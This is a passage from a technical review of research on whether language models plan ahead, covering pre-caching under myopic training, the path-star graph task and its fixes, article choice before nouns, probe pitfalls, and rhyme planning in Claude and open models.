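Rofin and colleagues used myopic training to remove pre-caching. To remove circuit sharing, they used one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. All models reached at least 96% accuracy on Majority. On Conditioned Majority, the myopic models reached only 76%, with or without shared weights, while the others reached 99% or more. Removing circuit sharing alone did no harm, since errors at later positions could still train the first set of weights to prepare information for those positions.

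This suggests that pre-caching lets a model learn intermediate results that never help predict the next token at any position. Myopic training gives the model no signal to learn such results, so it can't learn any method that builds on them. Language models also mark tokens with their predecessors to find earlier occurrences of a phrase and copy what followed. When Kim disabled the three attention heads that do this most in various models with separate weights for storing context and predicting, the loss on tokens that the model could have copied rose by 0.095 to 0.202 nats. Disabling control heads raised it by at most 0.020. In ordinary text, though, the preceding word also helps predict the next one, so these marks may begin as breadcrumbs.

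### Board squares that do not affect the next move

Othello is a harder test. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and the discs already there determine which moves are legal. Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained only on lists of moves represent the board, but that this representation is fragile. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on random games. They called an occupied square relevant if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves, and irrelevant otherwise. An optimal next-token predictor could ignore the irrelevant squares.

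Linear probes recovered relevant squares better than irrelevant ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. To explain it, Rofin and colleagues used the probes' directions to define what the finished model's hidden states encode about each square. They then repeated the training run with the same initial weights and data order. At each step, they calculated how much each part of the gradient moved the hidden state towards its final reading for that square, and added up these contributions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals.

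| Part of the gradient | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helped the model represent relevant squares and had no clear effect on irrelevant ones. The model still learned the irrelevant squares, mostly from the shared part and to a lesser extent from the pre-cached part. This seems to explain both earlier findings. The model represents the whole board because a square that is irrelevant now will matter at other positions, and it represents irrelevant squares less reliably because they lack the direct signal.

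Pre-caching seems to matter here even though the pre-cached totals are small. When Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model myopically, it represented the board much worse, trained less stably and never matched the ordinary model. The two results can both be right because the table counts only signals that pass through the one hidden state under study, while myopic training blocks later errors at every position at once. The table's figures are also rough, since they come from a single training run and cover 16 central squares at every fourth move. Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual positions as noisy.

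### What the two myopia experiments on text measure

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This difference of 0.76 nats is more than six times the gap that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. The two studies used different models and texts, and they also blocked the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues blocked it at the earlier hidden state, before the model computes keys and values from that state. Rofin and colleagues blocked it after that computation, so an error on a later token could not improve the weights that produce the earlier keys and values. Their myopic models lost all of the training that prepares earlier states for later use, and also part of the training for reading those states. The larger gap therefore probably overstates the value of pre-caching in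 Wu and colleagues' sense.

Myopic models can still read earlier tokens with this signal blocked, since they solved Majority, which required reading ten earlier letters. In the story models, probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well after myopic training as after ordinary training. The exception among the features tested was how far into the original story a token lies, which the model had to infer from a 64-token excerpt. In the middle layers, the pre-cached signal contributed more to this feature than the direct signal did.

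*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports preliminary experiments with another architecture that hint at a similar division. A model trained without passing error signals back through time kept some ability to model language but could no longer match concepts between languages when translating. Both results suggest that local structure needs less preparation than more abstract properties do, though neither tests this directly.

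### Looking ahead without pre-caching

Probes on large models can predict some tokens beyond the next one, and Wu and colleagues had offered pre-caching as a possible reason. Rofin and colleagues tested this idea on Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google with about two billion parameters. They could not replay its training, so they used a measure that needs only the finished model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features of which few are active at once, supplied about 14,500 features from one layer. For each feature, they removed it at a token where it was strongly active and compared the change in the model's later predictions with the change in its next one:

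$$Q=\frac{\text{total change in predictions at later positions}}{\text{change in the prediction of the next token}}$$

A high $Q$ marks a feature that mainly serves later tokens. Under simplifying assumptions, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct signal for the finished model, though not over the whole of its training. The features with the highest $Q$ mostly concerned programming, such as class and method definitions. That makes sense, because opening a definition constrains code many tokens later. But many features with the lowest $Q$ also concerned code, so a feature's subject doesn't determine whether it mainly serves later tokens.

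Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict from the same hidden state tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and checked which features the maps relied on. Features with a high $Q$ contributed less to these predictions than features with a low $Q$. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, meaning that look-ahead arises because nearby tokens depend on similar features rather than because the model prepares for them.

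That conclusion seems right for short-range look-ahead in this model, but it doesn't extend easily to planning in general. A feature that tracks an open class definition may govern the form of the next hundred tokens without indicating which word comes fourth, so it would add little to a map that predicts single words. A rhyme word chosen ten tokens in advance would also be outside the test's range.

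The two papers thus agree more than their gaps for ordinary text suggest. Wu and colleagues ask how much accuracy a model loses when later errors cannot shape earlier states, and Rofin and colleagues ask which errors produced a particular feature. Both find that transformers pre-cache when a task needs an intermediate result, and that much of what looks like preparation in ordinary text is a by-product of predicting the next token. Circuit sharing is another source of such by-products, and myopic training does not remove it, so finding a feature that is useless for the next token is not enough to show pre-caching.

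### Whether present and future compete

If one hidden state has to serve both the next prediction and later ones, giving each job its own hidden state should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, insert an extra slot after every token. The model predicts the next token from this extra slot, which later positions can no longer access after 64 tokens. The original token's slot makes no prediction and stays in the cache.

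This lowered the loss by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. The extra slots also roughly double the computation per token, so Monea and colleagues trained a control that has the same slots but uses the extra one for both jobs. Separating the jobs lowered the loss by 0.021 nats relative to this control at the smallest size and by 0.020 at the largest. So the extra computation seems to explain why the total gain grows with scale, while the benefit of separation itself stays about constant.

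Kim compared models with equal computation and equal numbers of parameters, excluding embedding tables. Using separate weights for storing context and for predicting lowered the loss by 0.027 nats at 92 million parameters. Letting every prediction layer read the finished context states lowered it by a further 0.037 nats, but this changes what the model can read.

These benefits are close to the 0.02 nats that Wu and colleagues measured as the local myopia bonus in GPT-2. The methods differ too much for the similar numbers to be strong evidence, but all the results suggest that present and future predictions compete within a hidden state, and that this raises the loss only slightly at these model sizes.

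### Larger models and longer texts

Today's largest models are far bigger than any in these experiments and handle texts thousands of times longer than 64 tokens. If the trend in the Pythia runs continues, they pre-cache considerably more than GPT-2. But long texts could also favour breadcrumbs, because later positions have more earlier features to reuse. The largest models are also trained further on their own outputs, often with rewards for a correct final answer. The argument that a model has no reason to make its later text easier to predict assumes a fixed training text, so it does not apply to that stage.

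A direct measurement would require training a myopic counterpart of a large model from scratch, which would take roughly as much compute as training the original. Tracing features through training requires a complete second run, with extra gradient calculations at every step. The ratio $Q$ takes much less compute and would work on any model whose hidden states researchers can edit. But it describes only what a feature does in the finished model, and a feature that now helps predict later tokens may have first emerged because it helped predict the next one.

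## When the first step already needs the plan: the path-star task

A model that copies eight bits can leave the work until the first copied bit is due. In other tasks, the first token of the answer already depends on where the answer has to end, as with the driver at A who must turn towards B or C at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) studied this situation in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a small route-finding puzzle, the path-star task. Models they trained on it in the ordinary way chose the first step at random.

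### One choice among five arms

A path-star graph has a centre and several separate arms of equal length. With five arms of four nodes each, it has 21 nodes and 20 edges. Each graph gets new node labels, drawn at random from 0 to 99, for example:

- 7 → 31 → 58 → 4 → 92
- 7 → 15 → 66 → 40 → 23
- 7 → 83 → 12 → 77 → 50
- 7 → 29 → 61 → 35 → 88
- 7 → 46 → 9 → 70 → 18

The model's prompt lists the 20 edges in random order (12–77, 7–46, 40–23, 7–83 and so on), always with the node nearer the centre first. It then gives the start, 7, and a goal at the end of one arm, say 50. The model has to write the path 7, 83, 12, 77, 50.

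| Token to write | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| 7 | Copy the start from the prompt |
| 83 | Find out which of the five arms ends in 50 |
| 12 | Find the edge that begins with 83 |
| 77 | Find the edge that begins with 12 |
| 50 | Find the edge that begins with 77, or copy the goal |

Choosing 83 is the only step that requires look-ahead. Five edges begin with 7, and the model has to pick the one that leads to 50. The easiest way is to work backwards. The only edge ending in 50 begins with 77, the only edge ending in 77 begins with 12, and the only edge ending in 12 begins with 83.

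The model cannot defer this search, because 83 is the only correct token after 7. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the five arms has a loss of $\ln 5\approx 1.61$ nats at that token. The open question is whether training removes this loss.

### The shortcut under teacher forcing

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of the same shape until it fit them perfectly. On new graphs of that shape, all three found the right path about one time in five, the rate expected from guessing.

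| Model | Correct path, ordinary order | Correct path, reversed order | Follows a randomly chosen arm to its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 19.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

Their explanation starts with teacher forcing. When the model learns to predict 12, the correct 83 is already in its input, so it only has to find the edge that begins with 83. The same lookup gives 77 and 50. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the lookup, the later nodes have almost no loss and contribute almost no training signal. The remaining signal for learning to search backwards from the goal comes from one token, 83.

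The last column of the table shows the results of a test for this shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step, and the models followed that arm to its end even when the goal was on another arm.

A single token gives a weak training signal here because it gives no partial credit. To predict 83, the model has to get three lookups right, and getting only two right is no better than guessing. If a learner has $C$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, it may have to search through $C^l$ combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that the search shrinks to about $C$ attempts for a learner inclined to repeat one operation at every step. The path-star task requires exactly this repetition, so the exponential bound is a weaker explanation of the failure than it first appears.

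Removing the shortcut is not enough to fix the problem. GPT-2 Large scored 18.9% when trained to predict only the first step, with no later nodes to look up. The shortcut therefore doesn't seem to make the first step harder than it is in isolation. But it lets the model predict the later tokens without learning the intermediate lookups, which those tokens could otherwise have taught it.

Writing the path backwards makes the task easy, because every node beyond the centre has exactly one edge leading into it. The model copies 50, then looks up 77, 12 and 83 in turn, and never has to choose between edges. It can defer each lookup until the text reaches it. The graph itself is therefore not too difficult for these models. The ordinary order is hard because the model must do all three lookups before it can write the result of the first.

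Some other training objectives also avoid the failure. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer trained to predict several future tokens learns to trace the path back from its end. Teoh and colleagues report close to 100% accuracy for next-latent prediction.

### Errors in learning and errors in generation

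A more familiar criticism of next-token models is that their errors accumulate during generation. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has only about a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake. This criticism assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor that makes occasional errors.

On the path-star task, the model goes wrong at the first step in four cases out of five and makes hardly any errors afterwards. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, accuracy on the rest of the path barely fell, even for paths of length 40. This failure also needs a different remedy from occasional slips, which a procedure that checks the output and backtracks can repair. In this small puzzle, the procedure could also reject wrong paths until the model happened to start down the right arm, but the model would still be unable to choose the arm itself.

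### Small changes that make the task learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan offered the task as evidence that next-token training can fail at planning. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, gives the most detailed reply. Small decoders failed on the original task even with 100 million newly generated graphs and only nine nodes per graph. But several minor changes let them learn it, most of them without giving up teacher forcing or the next-token loss:

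- Frydenlund hid some of the correct earlier nodes during training. With 83 and 12 hidden, the model can find 77 by one lookup back from the goal. With only 83 hidden, it can find 12 by two.
- The prompt named any node on the arm as the goal, and not always the last one. If the goal is 12, choosing the first step takes a single lookup.
- Training mixed graphs with arms of different lengths.
- Training used trees with extra branches, and the test used ordinary path-star graphs.

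Each change gives the model easier versions of the search it has to learn. Frydenlund calls this subtask decomposition and argues that the original task prevents it by giving the model too much help, since providing the correct previous node makes every intermediate lookup unnecessary. On this account, the shortcut does not by itself prevent learning, because models still learn the task when training mixes arm lengths or goals, even though the shortcut remains available.

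Frydenlund also questions whether planning is the hard part. In one experiment, models had to match the first node of each arm with its last node before writing the path. This requires following edges but not choosing between arms, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could list the first nodes correctly but usually failed to find the matching last nodes. Frydenlund concludes that reconstructing an arm is difficult and that planning is not. The distinction seems partly a matter of definition, because a model that cannot follow an arm internally has no basis for choosing one. But the result does show that the models struggle to chain several lookups within one forward pass, even when they don't have to compare arms.

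None of these changes kept working as Frydenlund added arms or made them longer. The account also doesn't explain why a model needs easier versions. Frydenlund had already proved in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that a decoder can represent a solution with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with arm length, so the difficulty must be in learning one.

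Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the training text in *Looking beyond the next token*. They inserted a later part of the path, such as "12, 77", just before the first choice in some examples, and kept the usual loss and teacher forcing. With five arms of the standard length, accuracy rose from 20% to 100%, even when the trained model wrote the path directly, without inserted nodes. With two arms and a path length of ten, direct answers stayed at 50%, the rate for guessing, but accuracy reached 91% when the model first wrote a later part of the path itself. The model seems to have needed to work out its plan in the text for the longer search.

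### More examples, and a loss on the graph

Next-token training can also succeed on the unchanged puzzle. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary decoders on up to 50 million different graphs and computed the loss on the list of edges as well as on the path. Accuracy exceeded 95% for most graph sizes. When they used the same number of examples but computed the loss on the path alone, training failed to converge.

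Predicting a shuffled list of random labels surprisingly helps, and Trainin and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is that a node that ends one edge often begins another, so predicting the list rewards the model for tracking which edges connect. Pretraining on ordinary text usually computes a loss on every token, so this setup is closer to normal language-model training than one that scores only the answer.

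Accuracy first levelled off at the rate for guessing and only later jumped towards 100%. A run stopped at this plateau would look like a permanent failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes over the data, but always on the same 200,000 graphs, which the models could memorise.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had already obtained strong results on more general graphs. Their models predicted only the next node on the way to a goal, so there was no later path to look up. They trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million examples, with every search depth equally common. It became nearly perfect on new graphs, including star-shaped ones, whereas GPT-2 Large reached only 18.9% when it also learned from the first step alone. The mix of easier and harder searches in the training set probably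 explains much of the difference, but the six-layer model also saw thousands of times more examples and had no causal mask, so every position could read the whole graph.

Saparov and colleagues then examined how the model searched. The hidden state at each node stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. In the example above, the state at 83 might record that 12 is reachable, while the state at 12 records 77. After one merge, the state at 83 also records 77. Because a merge can double the distance covered, the model doesn't need a separate layer for every edge. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which $k$ layers without a causal mask look ahead $1+2^{k-3}$ steps, or nine steps for six layers.

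A decoder has less freedom to merge because the state at an edge can draw only on edges listed before it. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's prompts, the goal also comes after all the edges, so any connections the model computes while reading the graph must be useful for whichever goal follows. Frydenlund found evidence that the order of edges matters, since decoders learned the task when each arm's edges appeared in sequence, even with edges of other arms in between.

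Saparov and colleagues also found that fewer training runs learned to search when graphs had more nodes, and that larger models did not learn more reliably. Decoders showed the same pattern, and the models still had difficulty on larger graphs when they could write out the search step by step. But all these models were very small, so the trend is weak evidence about today's largest ones.

### When the graph is in the weights

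In the experiments so far, every prompt contains a new graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) instead used one enormous path-star graph throughout training. The model memorised the graph's edges from separate examples and learned the full paths to some of the endpoints. At test time, the prompt contained only one of the other endpoints, and the model had to write the path from the centre to that endpoint.

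Next-token training now worked. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with some paths ten steps long, models predicted the first step towards unseen endpoints with accuracy as high as 100%, even when the first step was the only path token they had trained on. By the all-or-nothing argument, this should have been harder than the original puzzle.

The way the models stored the graph explains this result. They gave the nodes of each arm similar embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. To choose the first step, a model could compare the endpoint's vector with those of the centre's neighbours and pick the closest. With a simple table of edges, it would have needed a chain of lookups from the endpoint to the centre. The similar embeddings emerged even when the models trained only on individual edges. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings to prevent this, the models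 failed to find the first step.

The edges determine the arms in both versions of the task. With a new graph, the model must work out the connections during a forward pass, while with a fixed graph, training has already done most of that computation and stored the result in the weights. A language model might likewise look ahead more easily among familiar facts than among facts that first appear in its prompt. The evidence so far comes only from symbolic graphs, and the main experiments gave the model each edge in both directions, along with extra tokens that allowed more computation before the answer.

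### Sibling discovery

Next-token training can also learn a task but need more data than necessary. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens in a task called sibling discovery. A hidden graph connects each parent to its own set of children. Each training text is a triplet of two children followed by their shared parent, and the model has to produce new valid triplets. The paper compares the task to writing a pun, where the writer has to think of the punchline first although the reader reaches it last.

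The efficient method is to pick a parent and then choose two of its children independently. For $m$ parents with $n$ children each, this requires learning roughly $mn$ parent-child links. But under teacher forcing, the model sees both children before it predicts the parent, so the parent is easy to look up. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the model then learns which pairs of children occur together, in order, and there are about $mn^2$ such pairs. With 10 parents and 100 children each, the model would learn roughly 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000 links.

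Unlike the path-star task, sibling discovery lets the model defer planning. Any child is a valid first token, and the model can choose the second child after writing the first. A perfect predictor doesn't need to select the parent in advance, but working from left to right requires extra data.

The estimate of $mn^2$ examples assumes that the model doesn't reuse what it learns from predicting the last token. That prediction requires learning which parent each child belongs to, and a model that also used this knowledge to choose the second child would need far fewer examples. The experiments suggest that such reuse is incomplete. After ordinary next-token training, Gemma 2B often repeated triplets from its training data. Adding a loss on several future tokens raised the share of its outputs that were valid, new and distinct by a factor of nearly five. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap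 to shrink as training data grows. In their tests on news summaries, the added loss made the larger models' outputs only slightly more diverse, and not on every dataset.

### Ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories might pose a similar problem. In their example, a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to be a double agent who failed on purpose. The writer has to decide that the friend is a double agent before describing the betrayal. Under teacher forcing, the betrayal is already in the model's input when it learns to predict the explanation, so the model may learn to explain twists but not to set them up. They present this as a conjecture and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

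The analogy is loose because the opening of a story rarely determines what happens next. Even a perfect predictor would spread its probability over many events, whereas the path-star prompt allows only one correct step. Closer matches are texts in which an early token depends on work that appears later or not at all, such as a verdict given before its reasons or the list of libraries at the top of a program. Addition is also a closer match, since the leading digit of a sum can depend on carries from the right. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer on three-digit sums, it learned from fewer examples if it wrote the answer's digits in reverse order.

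Natural text also mixes short arguments with long ones, and easy problems with hard ones. This kind of variety helped in the experiments of Frydenlund and of Saparov and colleagues. Frydenlund therefore expects the problem to be much weaker in more complex tasks. This seems plausible, but neither paper measured it on natural text. Saparov and colleagues did replace the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training went much as before. The wording was evidently not the obstacle, but the graphs still came from their own carefully balanced generator.

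Whether a model learns to plan before it predicts the first token that depends on the plan is determined by the training data. A single token can be too weak a signal for learning a long search, but training on easier versions of the same search, or applying the loss to more of the text, can make it learnable. On ordinary text, models will probably learn slowly and perform unreliably when they must look many steps ahead before the first word.

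## What counts as a stored plan: evidence from rhymes and single words

A pretrained language model faces a small look-ahead problem whenever it writes "a" or "an", because the correct article depends on the word that follows. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", for example, the model has to write "an" before "accountant". A couplet constrains the model less, since many openings can lead to the same rhyme. Researchers have used both to test whether models settle on a later word before writing it. They reached different conclusions, partly because they studied different models and required different evidence.

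### Three standards of evidence

The least demanding test for a stored plan is whether a probe can decode the later word from an earlier hidden state. A stricter test is whether changing that state changes the word. The strictest test also requires the words in between to change so that they lead to the new word. For example, if someone replaced "rabbit" with "habit" at the newline of the carrot couplet, the second line would have to lead up to "habit" instead of describing a starving animal.

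Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reserve the term "latent planning" for models that pass the strictest test. Given an input of $n$ tokens, the model must have an internal representation of a token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k>1$.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning one that $t$ fits.

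In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be only forward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. A test based on decoding alone would count far too much as planning. For example, if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many future tokens even though the task requires no planning.

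*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns the idea into a procedure for testing individual features. A feature $f$ is a direction, written $W_l[f]$, that a sparse autoencoder finds in layer $l$. Suppose the model is about to write $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$.

- Future-token encoding: multiplying $W_l[f]$ by the model's output matrix ranks $y_m$ among the top $K$ tokens.
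- Precursor influence: subtracting $\alpha W_l[f]$ from the hidden state at an earlier position changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

The model is planning for $y_m$ if a feature meets both conditions. It is improvising if the feature encodes $y_m$ but affects the output only at the position just before $y_m$. A third label, "can't say", covers cases where $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or where steering produces nonsense.

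These criteria are easier to automate than those of Hanna and Ameisen, but also looser, since the words in between only have to change, not lead to $y_m$. Nainani and colleagues applied the criteria to Google's Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming tasks and found that it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. In one task the model wrote the closed formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Suppressing a feature for the token "2" made it write a recursive function instead, so this counted as planning for the "2". But the feature was in the first layer, at the word "find" near the start of the prompt, where the model had done almost no computation. The feature evidently matters for the formula, but it is hard to see how the model could have chosen the formula by then.

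### The article before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models choose "a" or "an" correctly, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an". They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and put one completed example before each description. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

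Even if the small models didn't know the nouns, a parallel test suggests that this doesn't fully explain their results. In that test, five dogs are present and four leave, so the model has to write "there is 1". The small models got the number right but wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number once they reached it, but they didn't use it to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen examined the models with transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at once. At the word "is", the largest model had active features for "accountant", which activated other features that promoted "an". Setting the noun features to zero lowered the probability of a correct "an". Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the noun features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying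 randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation. The direction for "accountant" might happen to resemble the direction for "an", so that the noun feature raises the article's probability without any reasoning back from the noun. When they repeated the interventions with all other features held constant, the effects became much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the noun features' influence therefore runs through intermediate features that select the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, but that is much less plausible for "is 1 dog".

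The mechanism does not carry over to every language. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and interventions did little because few noun features were active. Chinese places a measure word between a number and its noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Swapping the noun features of two sentences produced the expected measure word 20% of the time in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

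*What's the plan?* reports an effect on articles in all 23 models tested, from one billion parameters up. Maar and colleagues took pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", averaged the hidden states at the end of questions that suggest each noun, and added the difference between the two averages during generation. The answers then used the article that matches the new noun, "a" or "an", more often. Such a shift in frequency is weaker evidence than a model choosing the right article unaided, so the result may not contradict the finding that small models ignore the noun. The averaged states may also carry the article itself along with the noun, a possibility that the experiment with constant features was designed to rule out.

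A model's choice between "a" and "an" is good evidence that it can reason back from a noun it hasn't written yet. This isn't evidence against deferred planning, because the very next token depends on that noun. A rhyming couplet is a better test of whether a model selects a word before it has to.

### How probes find plans that are not there

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate when they probe for plans: that a hidden state contains information about a possible future, that the model carried out a computation to construct that future, and that the information guides what the model does. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Correct behaviour doesn't establish any of them, since a model can reach the right answer in several ways.

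A powerful probe may do the computation itself, as with the shortest route through four roads. Sion's experiment shows how hard this is to rule out. A language model chose between paths in small worlds described in text, and a probe used the model's hidden states to predict how a path it did *not* choose would continue. The probe got both members of a matched pair of worlds right in 2% of cases. A baseline given only the text and the model's choice did so in 19.5%, and a probe would have to beat that figure to show anything about the hidden states.

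A follow-up exposed another problem, which was that a probe that could identify the chosen path could find the right unchosen one by elimination, without any information about where it led. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the choice and the vectors for the two remaining candidates were identical, and only which candidate continued was different. A decoder that relies on the choice and those vectors must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. The probe's accuracy was 52.1%, which is compatible with chance ($p=0.18$).

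A probe can also often guess common words, and these correct guesses can be mistaken for foresight unless the probe is compared with a baseline based on word frequency. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on ordinary passages from The Pile, a large collection of text, to predict tokens at various distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only how often each token occurs.

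A probe can use correlations in the text to predict what comes later. Earlier researchers asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and treated a probe's ability to predict the animal as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test, and on Meta's Llama-3-8B the probe reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 on the four most common animals. They then replaced the hidden states at the probed position in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models tested, the output switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one.

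The opening of a story makes some animals more likely than others, and the last hidden state reflects the opening, so a probe could predict the animal well even if the model had not selected one. The continuations also showed no sign that the model was preparing for a particular animal, since "A small, curious" can come before "fox" or almost any other animal.

### What a failed test leaves open

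However, the animal experiment doesn't show that the models had no plan, because the rest of the original prompt was still in the attention cache. In Sion's terms, a failed test is evidence only about a particular instrument and the states it was applied to, so it doesn't establish that a plan is absent.

A linear probe may also miss information that the model stores in nonlinear form, or fail because it has too little training data. Either problem could have contributed to the null result on ordinary text. A linear probe from the hidden states of Qwen3-32B to its vocabulary has nearly 780 million weights, and Ma and Rui trained their probes on 1,000 passages. The probes also had to predict the exact token, so they would have missed a plan for the topic of the next sentence or the form of a list. The result does rule out the claim that such probes can read words eight tokens ahead from every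 hidden state in every text.

In couplets, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average, and probes trained on only 1,000 couplets predicted it far better than the corresponding probes on ordinary text. Some information about the rhyme can therefore be read at the newline, but this doesn't show whether the models use it.

### "Rabbit" at the newline

The strongest evidence that a model uses a rhyme word stored at the newline still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues traced the influences on "rabbit" using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. Features active at "it" in "grab it" activated features for the rhyme sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. Those word features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce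 "like" in the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons.

Interventions supported this account at all three levels. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that suited "habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both candidates and injected one for "green" at each position in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. Some of the new lines lead up to that word well, such as one in which stories "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", but others hardly do, such as "who tried to be helpful and green".

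Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They present their cases as examples of what the model can do, chosen partly because their tools worked well on them.

Anthropic reports a similar result for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. For the carrot couplet, the descriptions include a plan to end on "rabbit". These descriptions are a kind of decoding, so on their own they meet only the least demanding standard for a stored plan.

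### Where open models keep the rhyme

When Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, it generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both of their criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last position, where they combined cues about the sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". The model seems to have produced a good rhyme without planning it in advance.

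Ma and Rui compared positions in a wider range of models. They replaced the hidden states at one position, in all layers at once, with states from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with that other word, in 100 completions per model and position.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
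| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could also read the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing the states there made almost no difference. These models kept using information from the last word of the first line. The newline may contain the rhyme simply because attention there copies information from the preceding word, and nothing in the second line seems to depend on that copy.

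In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, when Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the last word lost most of its influence around layer 30 of 62, while the newline's influence rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. Replacing the signal these heads bring to the newline was enough to redirect 57% of the rhymes, but no head had a measurable effect alone.

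The high figures for the last word show where these models get the constraint on the rhyme, but not that they have chosen a word that satisfies it. Replacing the states at "fright" with those at "fear", starting from the lowest layer, is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. A model that improvises would also switch its rhyme, because the earlier word it rhymes with would have a different sound. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline may pass on a sound rather than a particular word, because the measure counts any word that rhymes with "fear". In Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found features for individual words.

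*What's the plan?* finds much the same division by steering. Adding a direction for another rhyme to the activations at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models, typically in the lower layers. Doing so at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the newline effect was pronounced in a 9-billion-parameter model but not in a 70-billion-parameter one.

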